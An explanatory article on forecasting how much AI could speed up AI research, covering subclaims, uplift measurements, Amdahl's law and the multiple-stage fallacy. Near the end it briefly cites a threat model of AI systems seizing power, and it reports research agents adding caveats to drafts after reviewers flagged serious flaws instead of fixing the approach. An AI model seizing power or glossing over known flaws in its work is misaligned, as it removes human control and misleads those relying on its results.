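# Forecasting how much AI could speed up AI research: breaking the forecast into subclaims and putting them back together

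## The question and its parts

AI research speedup is the increase in the pace of AI progress that comes from using AI systems to do AI research. AI companies already use them this way. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It is unclear how much this will speed up progress. Forecasts range from a modest gain that soon levels off to an acceleration that produces years of progress in months.

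In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use economic models to show where that single step can fail. New ideas may become harder to find, or some input that machines cannot supply may run short. So a forecast of how much AI could speed up AI research contains several separate claims, and people can disagree about any one of them.

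Forecasters who leave those claims unstated tend to talk past each other. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened repeatedly at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The participants, who came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, expected automation to unfold in different ways. One remedy is to break the forecast into subclaims, the events or quantities it depends on, and to put a number on each.

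### What AI research consists of

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Toner and colleagues divide it by the two main research jobs at the leading companies, which overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, make sure it does not crash, fix bugs, make programs run faster and assemble datasets.

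An improvement might start with a researcher's idea for a new way to filter the text a model learns from. Someone codes the idea and tests it on small models, which are cheap to train. If the results look good, the company builds the change into a full training run, which adjusts a large model's internal parameters using enormous amounts of data. The longest runs can take three months or more. Every step after the idea uses compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

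AI systems can take over work at each of these points. They write and debug code, grade other models' answers, and filter training data, a job that once needed human judgement. An employee of one leading company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models.

Coming up with research ideas is harder to hand over to AI, though less so than before. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between a floor and a ceiling on performance, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to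 production-scale models.

AI research differs from most other work that AI can help with because its product, better AI, can be used to do more of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. The loop is fastest for software (algorithms, data and code) because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately. Better chips also help, but they take years of manufacturing and construction. In another loop, more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute.

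Many writers call all this recursive self-improvement, a term with no settled meaning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed the competing usages in a July 2026 note. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use the term for any feedback in which a model's capabilities help improve models, which already exists. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which does not yet exist.

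The confusion goes beyond these three camps. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert also requires the loop to keep running without losing efficiency, and he expects friction to prevent that. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Clark using the term in two senses, a "maximalist" one (the autonomous successor) and a "prosaic" one (a compounding gain in the productivity of AI labs). *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same vocabulary used for everything from a model revising its own answer to AI systems conducting research.

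A forecaster can therefore consistently say yes to recursive self-improvement in one sense and no in another. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. "Intelligence explosion" also has more than one definition. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The second, looser definition is more useful for forecasting because nothing physical reaches infinity.

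### Speedup and its baseline

Speedup is how many times faster AI progress runs than at a stated baseline, and the number is close to meaningless without that baseline. Suppose AI progress in 2029 runs twelve times as fast as in 2026, and extra staff and chips would have tripled the pace even without AI help. The speedup is then twelve relative to 2026 and four relative to 2029 without AI help. Both figures are correct, so two forecasters using different baselines can seem to disagree when they don't.

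Uplift is a different quantity, which measures how much more a person or team gets done with AI tools than without them. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated their output was about four times as high with the model Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. This second figure compares the same work with and without AI, but it relies on people's impressions. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the true gain. Neither measures how much AI progress speeds up, because a team that writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

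Forecasters often measure AI progress in terms of computing power. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a new method reaches the same level with half the compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A company with twice the compute and algorithms twice as efficient has four times the effective compute, and it can expect roughly the model that four times the compute would have produced with the old algorithms. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

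The multiplication assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, which is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate the yearly gain from algorithms at 1.5 times for small training runs and 2.5 times for the largest. If some improvements help only with a lot of compute, algorithmic progress would bring smaller gains once compute stopped growing.

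"Ten times faster" refers to the rate of growth, so a year's progress at the old pace would take about five weeks. A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples in an ordinary year. At ten times that pace, it would triple ten times in a year, a gain of about 59,000-fold. It is uncertain how much room there is for such gains before AI reaches computational and physical limits.

### Credences and conditional probabilities

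A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A conditional probability is the probability of a claim assuming that another claim is true. For example, a forecaster might give 40% to the claim that AI will do nearly all AI research by the end of 2029, and 30% to the claim that AI progress will be ten times faster by 2032. If she assumes that the automation happens, she raises the 30% to 60%. Her probability that both claims are true is 40% of 60%, or 24%.

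Two claims are independent if learning that one is true would not change the probability of the other. This forecaster's claims are not independent. If she had treated them as independent, she would have multiplied 40% by 30% and got 12%, half the probability she gives to both being true.

### Five subclaims

Consider the forecast that broad AI progress will come to run at least ten times faster than in 2026. Five subclaims together make the case for it:

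- AUTOMATION: AI does nearly all AI research work by the end of 2029.
- EFFORT: Research effort then grows many times over.
- RETURNS: Diminishing returns are weak enough for progress to feed on itself.
- BOTTLENECKS: Neither compute nor data caps the gain.
- BREADTH: The gains reach beyond tasks that are easy to check.

AUTOMATION concerns what AI systems actually do, which may lag behind what they could do. Even when AI can match human researchers at equal cost, companies may keep using people because of regulation or slow adoption. The case for expecting automation soon is that AI research happens mostly on computers, has many clear measures of success, and would give a large competitive advantage to whoever automates it. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. But Toner and colleagues describe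 an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that only people can do. In that case, progress could be very fast even if AUTOMATION remained false.

Chan and colleagues roughly estimate EFFORT from the computing capacity of OpenAI, which can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by that figure gives a workforce of 20 million, which Chan and colleagues say could be off by a factor of about ten in either direction. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate depends on expert-level systems costing about as much to run as today's. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity, though a company with paying customers would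 use only part of its capacity for research.

Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate one another's work and the easy discoveries would be made first. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour. RETURNS is the claim that each advance in AI enlarges the research workforce by enough to more than offset this rising need for labour. Economists express this condition as a threshold for the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort.

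The subclaim BOTTLENECKS is true when the bottlenecks do not bind, so its name can mislead. Whether compute is a bottleneck depends largely on whether useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale, yet researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success. Data may also run short, since the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got round the shortage by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed.

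That method works where a computer can check the answer, and BREADTH concerns all other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy, and in their model the loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could advance quickly in software and mathematics while biology or materials science continued at close to the old pace. Some CSET participants found it self-evident that an AI good enough to do AI research would do well at many other things. Others thought each new field would require its own costly data.

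Even if all five subclaims are true, they don't prove that the speedup will reach tenfold. A long training run takes months no matter how many researchers are available, and this alone might keep the speedup below ten. Automation might also come in 2032, which would make AUTOMATION false but only delay the speedup. The subclaims also depend on one another. A shortage of compute would limit both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, so evidence against BOTTLENECKS is also evidence against EFFORT.

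Forecasters put such parts together in three main ways. Some treat the parts as events, estimate the probability of each one given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Others list milestones, such as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, and estimate the time from each one to the next. Economists tend to model a feedback loop and measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent.

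## Why measurements of today's speedup disagree

All three methods need a figure for how much AI already helps, and the published figures differ widely. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Technical workers surveyed in early 2026 thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic reported larger internal gains, fourfold in a staff poll and eightfold in merged code, but says AI is well short of doubling the pace of its progress.

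Much of this conflict comes from treating five different quantities as one:

- Speed on one task: how much less time a given piece of work takes with AI.
- Output per researcher: how much more a person gets done across the whole job.
- Research results: how many more findings or working methods come out at the end.
- Growth of algorithmic efficiency: how much faster the compute needed for a given capability falls.
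- Growth of capability: how much faster the models themselves improve.

Uplift is an increase in output per researcher, while speedup is an increase in how fast algorithmic efficiency or capability grows. A gain on a single task usually leads to a smaller gain in model capability, because each stage in between also depends on other factors. A researcher's output also depends on the tasks AI doesn't help with, results depend on asking good questions, algorithms depend on compute for experiments, and capability depends on compute for training.

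### Amdahl's law

The shrinkage between one task and a whole job follows a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes a researcher one unit of time, and a share p of that time goes to coding. If AI makes coding s times as fast, the coding takes p/s and everything else still takes 1 − p. The whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 40% of research time and becomes ten times faster, the project takes 64% of its original time (4% for coding and 60% for everything else), so it is 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 60% of the original time, so the project could be at most 1.67 times as fast. Anthropic has run into this effect. Once its engineers began producing much more code, human review became a bottleneck.

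Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same mix of coding and other work, but researchers have some freedom to change the mix. When code takes little time to write, they can run twenty versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which two to run. Economists often model this with a Cobb-Douglas production function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If coding took 40% of the time before AI, output is code to the power 0.4 times other work to the power 0.6. A researcher who spends the same hours on each kind of work but writes ten times as much code then gets 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times the output.

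So the same two facts about coding imply a gain of 1.56 or 2.5, depending on how well extra code can replace other work. The elasticity of substitution measures this. It is zero under Amdahl's law, where code cannot replace other work, and one under Cobb-Douglas.

### Speed on one task

METR ran the best-known experiment on task speed from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one, so that they couldn't save AI for the tasks where it helps most. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

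That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results the following February. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include zero.

METR doesn't trust these numbers either, and thinks they probably understate the gain. As AI became more useful, a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without it, so the keenest users stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided anything that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the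 problem worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, and could not say how long the first task had taken.

Much larger numbers come from narrow tasks that a computer can score. Before each release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4's average speedup was about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's was about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The 52x figure measures how much faster the code runs, not how much faster anyone does research, and Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was.

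### Output per researcher

Surveys cover the whole job but rely on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, how much AI had changed their work. The median answers to three questions about the value they produced were between 1.4 and 2 times, while the median answer to a question about speed was 3 times.

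METR had expected speed to come out higher, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Its example is an interactive dashboard that would have taken a researcher a long time to build by hand and isn't very important. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a researcher used to spend an eight-hour day on core research. With AI, she finishes the same research in six hours and spends the other two on a dashboard that would have taken her sixteen. The day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so she is three times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as three hours of her old research, the value of her day has risen from eight hours of that research to eleven, or about 1.4 times. Both figures are correct, but only the second is of much use for judging progress.

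Even the value figures may be unreliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's staff, who know how badly the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their speed, reported the lowest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed a gain of tenfold or more on at least two value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

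The fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff, published in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the company's assessment of the model's abilities and risks), has similar problems. Anthropic asked staff about projects they would have worked on regardless, which ought to exclude the dashboards. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys instead think about the tasks they now do with AI, which would raise their answers. The median of 4 is closer to METR's figure for speed than to any of its figures for value. Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to estimate the strength of the feedback loop, but they agree with Anthropic that it is probably too high.

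Still, Anthropic's researchers had early access to a stronger model and a lot of practice using it, so they could easily gain more than METR's mixed sample, which was 37% academics and PhD students. An uplift of 3 at Anthropic and 1.5 elsewhere would not be surprising.

Counting code avoids asking people how productive they feel, but it leaves open how much the code is worth. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated the uplift per researcher from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. He assumed that coding took half of research time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. Under a Cobb-Douglas model, these assumptions give an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

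Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 as the elasticity of substitution goes from 0.5 to 2. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will move their time to whatever is holding them up. They could then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become much more than eight times as fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they will spend more of the day coding, so a smaller gain in coding speed is enough to produce eight times as much code. With an elasticity of zero, as in Amdahl's law, the eightfold rise is impossible because useful code could at most double.

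The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, which is Kwa's rough central value, the real increase is 4.4 times. He gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08 after also allowing for AI being less help on high-stakes code. Staff may also be writing code that no one would have bothered with before. Kwa's overall guess is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

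Epoch AI, a research institute, tried to measure the amount of work that code represents instead of its length. It took the changes that 41 core contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex repository and had language models estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

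### Research results

More output is useful only if it leads to finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used matched comparisons to estimate the effect of adopting AI tools. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

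Most of the gain was lost before it reached users. MIT Sloan's summary of the study reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at just 0.25.

Kwa infers that code and other research work replace each other fairly well, which implies a higher elasticity. He calculates that at an elasticity of 0.3, eight times as much code would require coding to have become about 114 times faster, with researchers spending only 3.5% of their time on it. He considers this implausible. The two elasticities concern different inputs and different people, so both could be correct. But his inference assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code, and the GitHub data give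 good reason to doubt that. If much of Anthropic's new code is like the commits that never became releases, the elasticity could be low and the uplift below 2.

The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to results. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a dataset of over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, but this raised quarterly output, measured by code contributions, by only 3.6%. Even if Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, it doesn't follow that Anthropic gets five times as much done.

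Software releases also differ greatly from research findings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research more directly by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a tabular model was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for running the model, and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

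They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with little human help, but they lacked judgement. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent half of its model budget. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws in the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the approach. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems.

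Twelve of the collaborators made predictions before the experiment. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but this did not happen. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. The agents were better at engineering than these experts expected, but no better at research than expected.

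Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving a known score. But Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If Anthropic is right, an AI's failure to write a good NeurIPS paper matters less.

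AI has found it hard to improve even a known score when the starting code is highly optimised. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Starting from a highly optimised version, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved further gains of about 1% and 1.5%, on budgets of up to $10,000 per run. METR estimates that human work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain, though it considers that figure very uncertain. Anthropic's test gave such different results partly because its starting code left far more room for improvement. METR did not test any models released after Opus 4.8, and newer ones may do better.

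Anthropic has some evidence that models' research judgement is improving. It picked 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

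All these tests of AI working alone measure automation rather than uplift. An agent that can't finish a project by itself may still save a good researcher weeks by doing the engineering while she supplies the judgement.

### Growth of algorithms and of capability

The pace of algorithmic progress is closer to what forecasters care about, but outsiders can barely measure it. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3, 3.5 or 10 a year. The estimate of 3 covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The other two cover all training methods together, so the three estimates shouldn't be read as a trend from 3 to 10. Estimates of training compute are uncertain for models released since 2024, so no one outside the companies can tell whether algorithms have been improving faster in the years when AI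 could have helped.

Capability is easier to observe. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a person would need, used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. That is a 1.75-fold acceleration. These figures don't show how much of it AI caused, because the other inputs were growing too. Staff at the leading companies grew by two to three times a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity is growing by about 3.3 times a year.

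Isolating AI's contribution requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without it. Anthropic makes this estimate in its system cards. In the card for Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, the company judged that AI's acceleration of its overall pace of AI progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling, with the gains mostly in engineering. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration and was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's estimate of its overall pace is the most relevant measurement but one of the hardest to check, because the method behind it is not public.

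### Converting one figure into another

A fourfold uplift and a speedup below 2 can both be true, because researchers are only one input to research. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is roughly labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. Compute that a company would have bought anyway doesn't count as AI's contribution, so the speedup from AI is the labour uplift to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 gives a speedup of 1.8, and doubling the pace of research requires an uplift of 3.5.

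Faster algorithmic progress also speeds up capability by a smaller factor, because capability depends on training compute as well. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, it doubles about 1.6 times. Training compute has grown four to five times a year, or about 2.2 doublings, so effective compute doubles about 3.8 times a year. If algorithms improved twice as fast and training compute kept its pace, effective compute would double about 5.3 times a year, or 1.4 times the old rate. Capability progress should speed up by about the same factor, provided that each doubling of effective compute brings a similar gain and that better algorithms help equally at every scale.

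Applying both steps to the estimates of uplift gives the following:

| Uplift per researcher | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Speedup of capability growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (METR survey, lowest median for value) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 (METR survey, highest median for value) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's guess for Anthropic) | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff poll) | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Algorithmic progress doubles only in the last row, which uses the least reliable estimate of uplift. If Anthropic uses "AI progress" to mean capability, doubling it would take an uplift of about nine. Either way, Anthropic's statement that AI has not doubled its pace of progress is compatible with very large gains for individual researchers.

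The gain in output from speeding up a single task depends on the share of working time the task used to take. Given that share, Amdahl's law gives a conservative estimate of the gain and Cobb-Douglas gives a higher one. Measurements of code written should be adjusted down for wordy or barely useful code before being used in any formula. Survey estimates of speed should be replaced with estimates of value, and there is no known fixed ratio for converting one to the other.

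There is also no known conversion from output to research results. The table is based on the assumption that a researcher with twice the output contributes twice as much to progress. In ordinary software, 180% more commits yielded 30% more releases, but no one has shown that AI research loses a similar share of the gain, or that this share stays the same as models improve. METR thinks a controlled experiment, in which the same researchers work with and without AI, would be extremely informative. It would also be hard to organise, because METR has already had trouble with developers who would not give up their AI tools.

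## Breaking the forecast into events and multiplying their probabilities

We could measure today's speedup exactly and still not know how fast AI research will go in 2030. One way to estimate the probability of a tenfold speedup is to list the events that would lead to it, estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. Two people who disagree about the result can then look for the probability they disagree about. Critics think the method makes almost anything look unlikely.

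### The chain rule

The multiplication relies on the chain rule of probability. For four events A, B, C and D,

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives P(A and B). Multiplying that by P(C given A and B) gives the probability of all three events, and so on. The rule is exact for any number of events in any order, whether or not they are independent, as long as each factor is conditional on all the earlier events.

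Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to AUTOMATION, 90% to EFFORT given AUTOMATION, 50% to RETURNS given both, 60% to BOTTLENECKS given those three, and 70% to BREADTH given the other four. Her probability that all five subclaims are true is 7.6%.

The 7.6% is her probability that all five subclaims are true. Her probability of a tenfold speedup is different, because the speedup might not happen even if all five are true, and might happen even if one is false. If she gives the speedup a 70% chance when all five are true and a 15% chance otherwise, her total is 0.70 × 7.6% plus 0.15 × 92.4%, or about 19%. Nearly three quarters of that total comes from cases where at least one subclaim is false.

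A forecaster can also use the chain rule to work backwards from the overall probability. Someone who thinks it 50% likely that every stage will happen must give the stages an average probability of 87% if there are five, and 93% if there are ten. (The average here is the geometric mean, the single probability that would give the same product if every stage had it.) If one of the five stages gets only 60%, the other four must average 96%.

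| Probability at every stage | All of five stages | All of ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |

Few careful people like to assign 95% to a claim about the future of AI. But if 95% is the right probability at each of ten stages, a forecaster who assigns 85% to each will get a product of about 20% instead of 60%. Each estimate is only ten points too low, so a reader checking them one at a time would probably accept them all.

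### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who ran the polling and statistics site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver described "six stages of doom" that Donald Trump faced on the way to the Republican presidential nomination. A commenter in Archinect's *Architects for TRUMP* thread recalled in January 2016 that Silver had given Trump a 2% chance, which is close to the 1.6% that six stages at 50% each would give. Late in 2015, Silver still put the odds "considerably" below 20%, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. By May 2016, he was writing that Trump would win the nomination and that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

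Yudkowsky thinks three errors are usually involved. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's argument at length and answers it, because Yudkowsky had also used one of Kaufman's forecasts as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death would one day live again.

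Yudkowsky's main criticism is that forecasters fail to condition on the earlier stages. He suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his existing view of Trump rather than the view he would have held after watching Trump win until March. A candidate who has survived five stages at even odds is probably stronger than he first seemed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is strong and survives each stage with probability 90%, and a 90% chance that he is weak and survives each with probability 45%. His chance of surviving the first stage is then about 50%. If he survives five stages, he is probably strong, and his chance of surviving the sixth is 80%. His chance of surviving all six is 6%, about four times what a forecaster would get by using the first-stage figure for every stage.

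Forecasters can know that each probability should be conditional on the earlier events and still estimate it badly. Yudkowsky says that people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. Kaufman says his cryonics probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote to the original post explained. But he agrees that it is very hard to imagine several surprises and fully absorb them, and he takes such forecasts less seriously for that reason.

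The difficulty is worse when the same habit of thought affects every estimate. Someone who expects new technology to run into unforeseen snags will give low probabilities to AUTOMATION, RETURNS and BREADTH. If she then assumes that AI does nearly all AI research by 2029, she ought to trust that expectation less, but updating only her beliefs about automation is much easier. If other people had predicted automation by 2029, she would also have reason to give more weight to their forecasts for the remaining stages, even if she can't follow their arguments.

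Yudkowsky also objects that people prefer middling probabilities, so with enough stages "you can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero", even if the reader supplies the numbers. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages. Kaufman replies that he wanted cryonics to work, and that he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up before building his model. He admits to a related problem in his first version, which had so many "other" categories that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for other reasons.

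The remaining criticism is that forecasters ignore alternative routes to the outcome, so some of the listed events may not be necessary. Kaufman sees only one serious route to revival, scanning the brain and running it on a computer, and puts physical revival below 0.1%. Yudkowsky himself doubts that missing routes did much harm in Silver's case, and a candidate can hardly win a nomination without surviving the contests for it. Missing routes matter little when the outcome is very unlikely without the listed events. They matter a great deal for AI research speedup, because an AI company could reach a tenfold speedup late, or with people still doing some of the work.

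The chain rule is a theorem, so any error must lie either in the numbers or in treating the product as the probability of the outcome. A critic therefore has to identify which factor is too low or which route to the outcome is missing, not just point out that the forecast has ten stages. Some outcomes do require many things to go right, and Kaufman thinks listing them helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do. He notes that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and says this works much better than guessing the overall rate.

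Silver's failure is weak evidence that multiplying stages causes underestimates. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky was only guessing at how Silver had reached his numbers. *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, from a rival group of poll analysts at the Princeton Election Consortium, argues instead that commitment to "The Party Decides", a theory that party insiders largely determine the nominee, made it hard to accept what the polls showed. A forecaster who believed that theory would have underrated Trump even without splitting the question into stages. *Did data journalism lose*, from the same site, says analysts could first have recognised Trump as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016, so an August forecast was not obviously unreasonable at the time.

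### Lists of alternative routes

The opposite mistake is to list many ways in which something could happen, give each one a small probability, and end up with a large total. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ)

If there are eight independent routes to a tenfold speedup and each has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 57%. If each has a 3% chance, the total is 22%. Most people can't tell a 3% chance from a 10% chance by intuition, so the number of routes listed can determine the answer.

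In *How Not To Predict The Future*, Hickman (2024), an analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes doing this herself. In September 2022 she was asked whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed ways he might leave the post, including death, retirement, a coup and a change of title, and calculated a 72% chance that none of them would happen. The crowd on the forecasting platform gave him a 94% chance of staying. To get as low as 72%, she would have needed 33 such events with a 1% chance each. She had also treated the events as independent, although Xi could not both retire and be deposed.

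The choice between stages and routes can affect a forecast more than the care taken over the numbers. Hickman forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI using two models. One, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has six conditions, which run from powerful AI systems being feasible to their seizure of power amounting to an existential catastrophe. Her probabilities for these gave 16.1%. The other, by a colleague, uses the probabilities that AI will have the motive, the means and the opportunity, and that all three will coincide. Her numbers for that model gave 1.7%. The colleague's model has fewer factors but gave the lower result, so the number of factors cannot explain the gap. Much of the gap comes from the 10% she gave to AI having the means, since she gave every condition in Carlsmith's model at least 55%.

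Another forecaster, Eli Lifland, points out that Carlsmith's model has a single path to disaster, so disaster doesn't happen if any step fails. A model with many ways for things to go wrong and only a few ways for them to go right would be just as easy to write, and might give a much higher probability of disaster.

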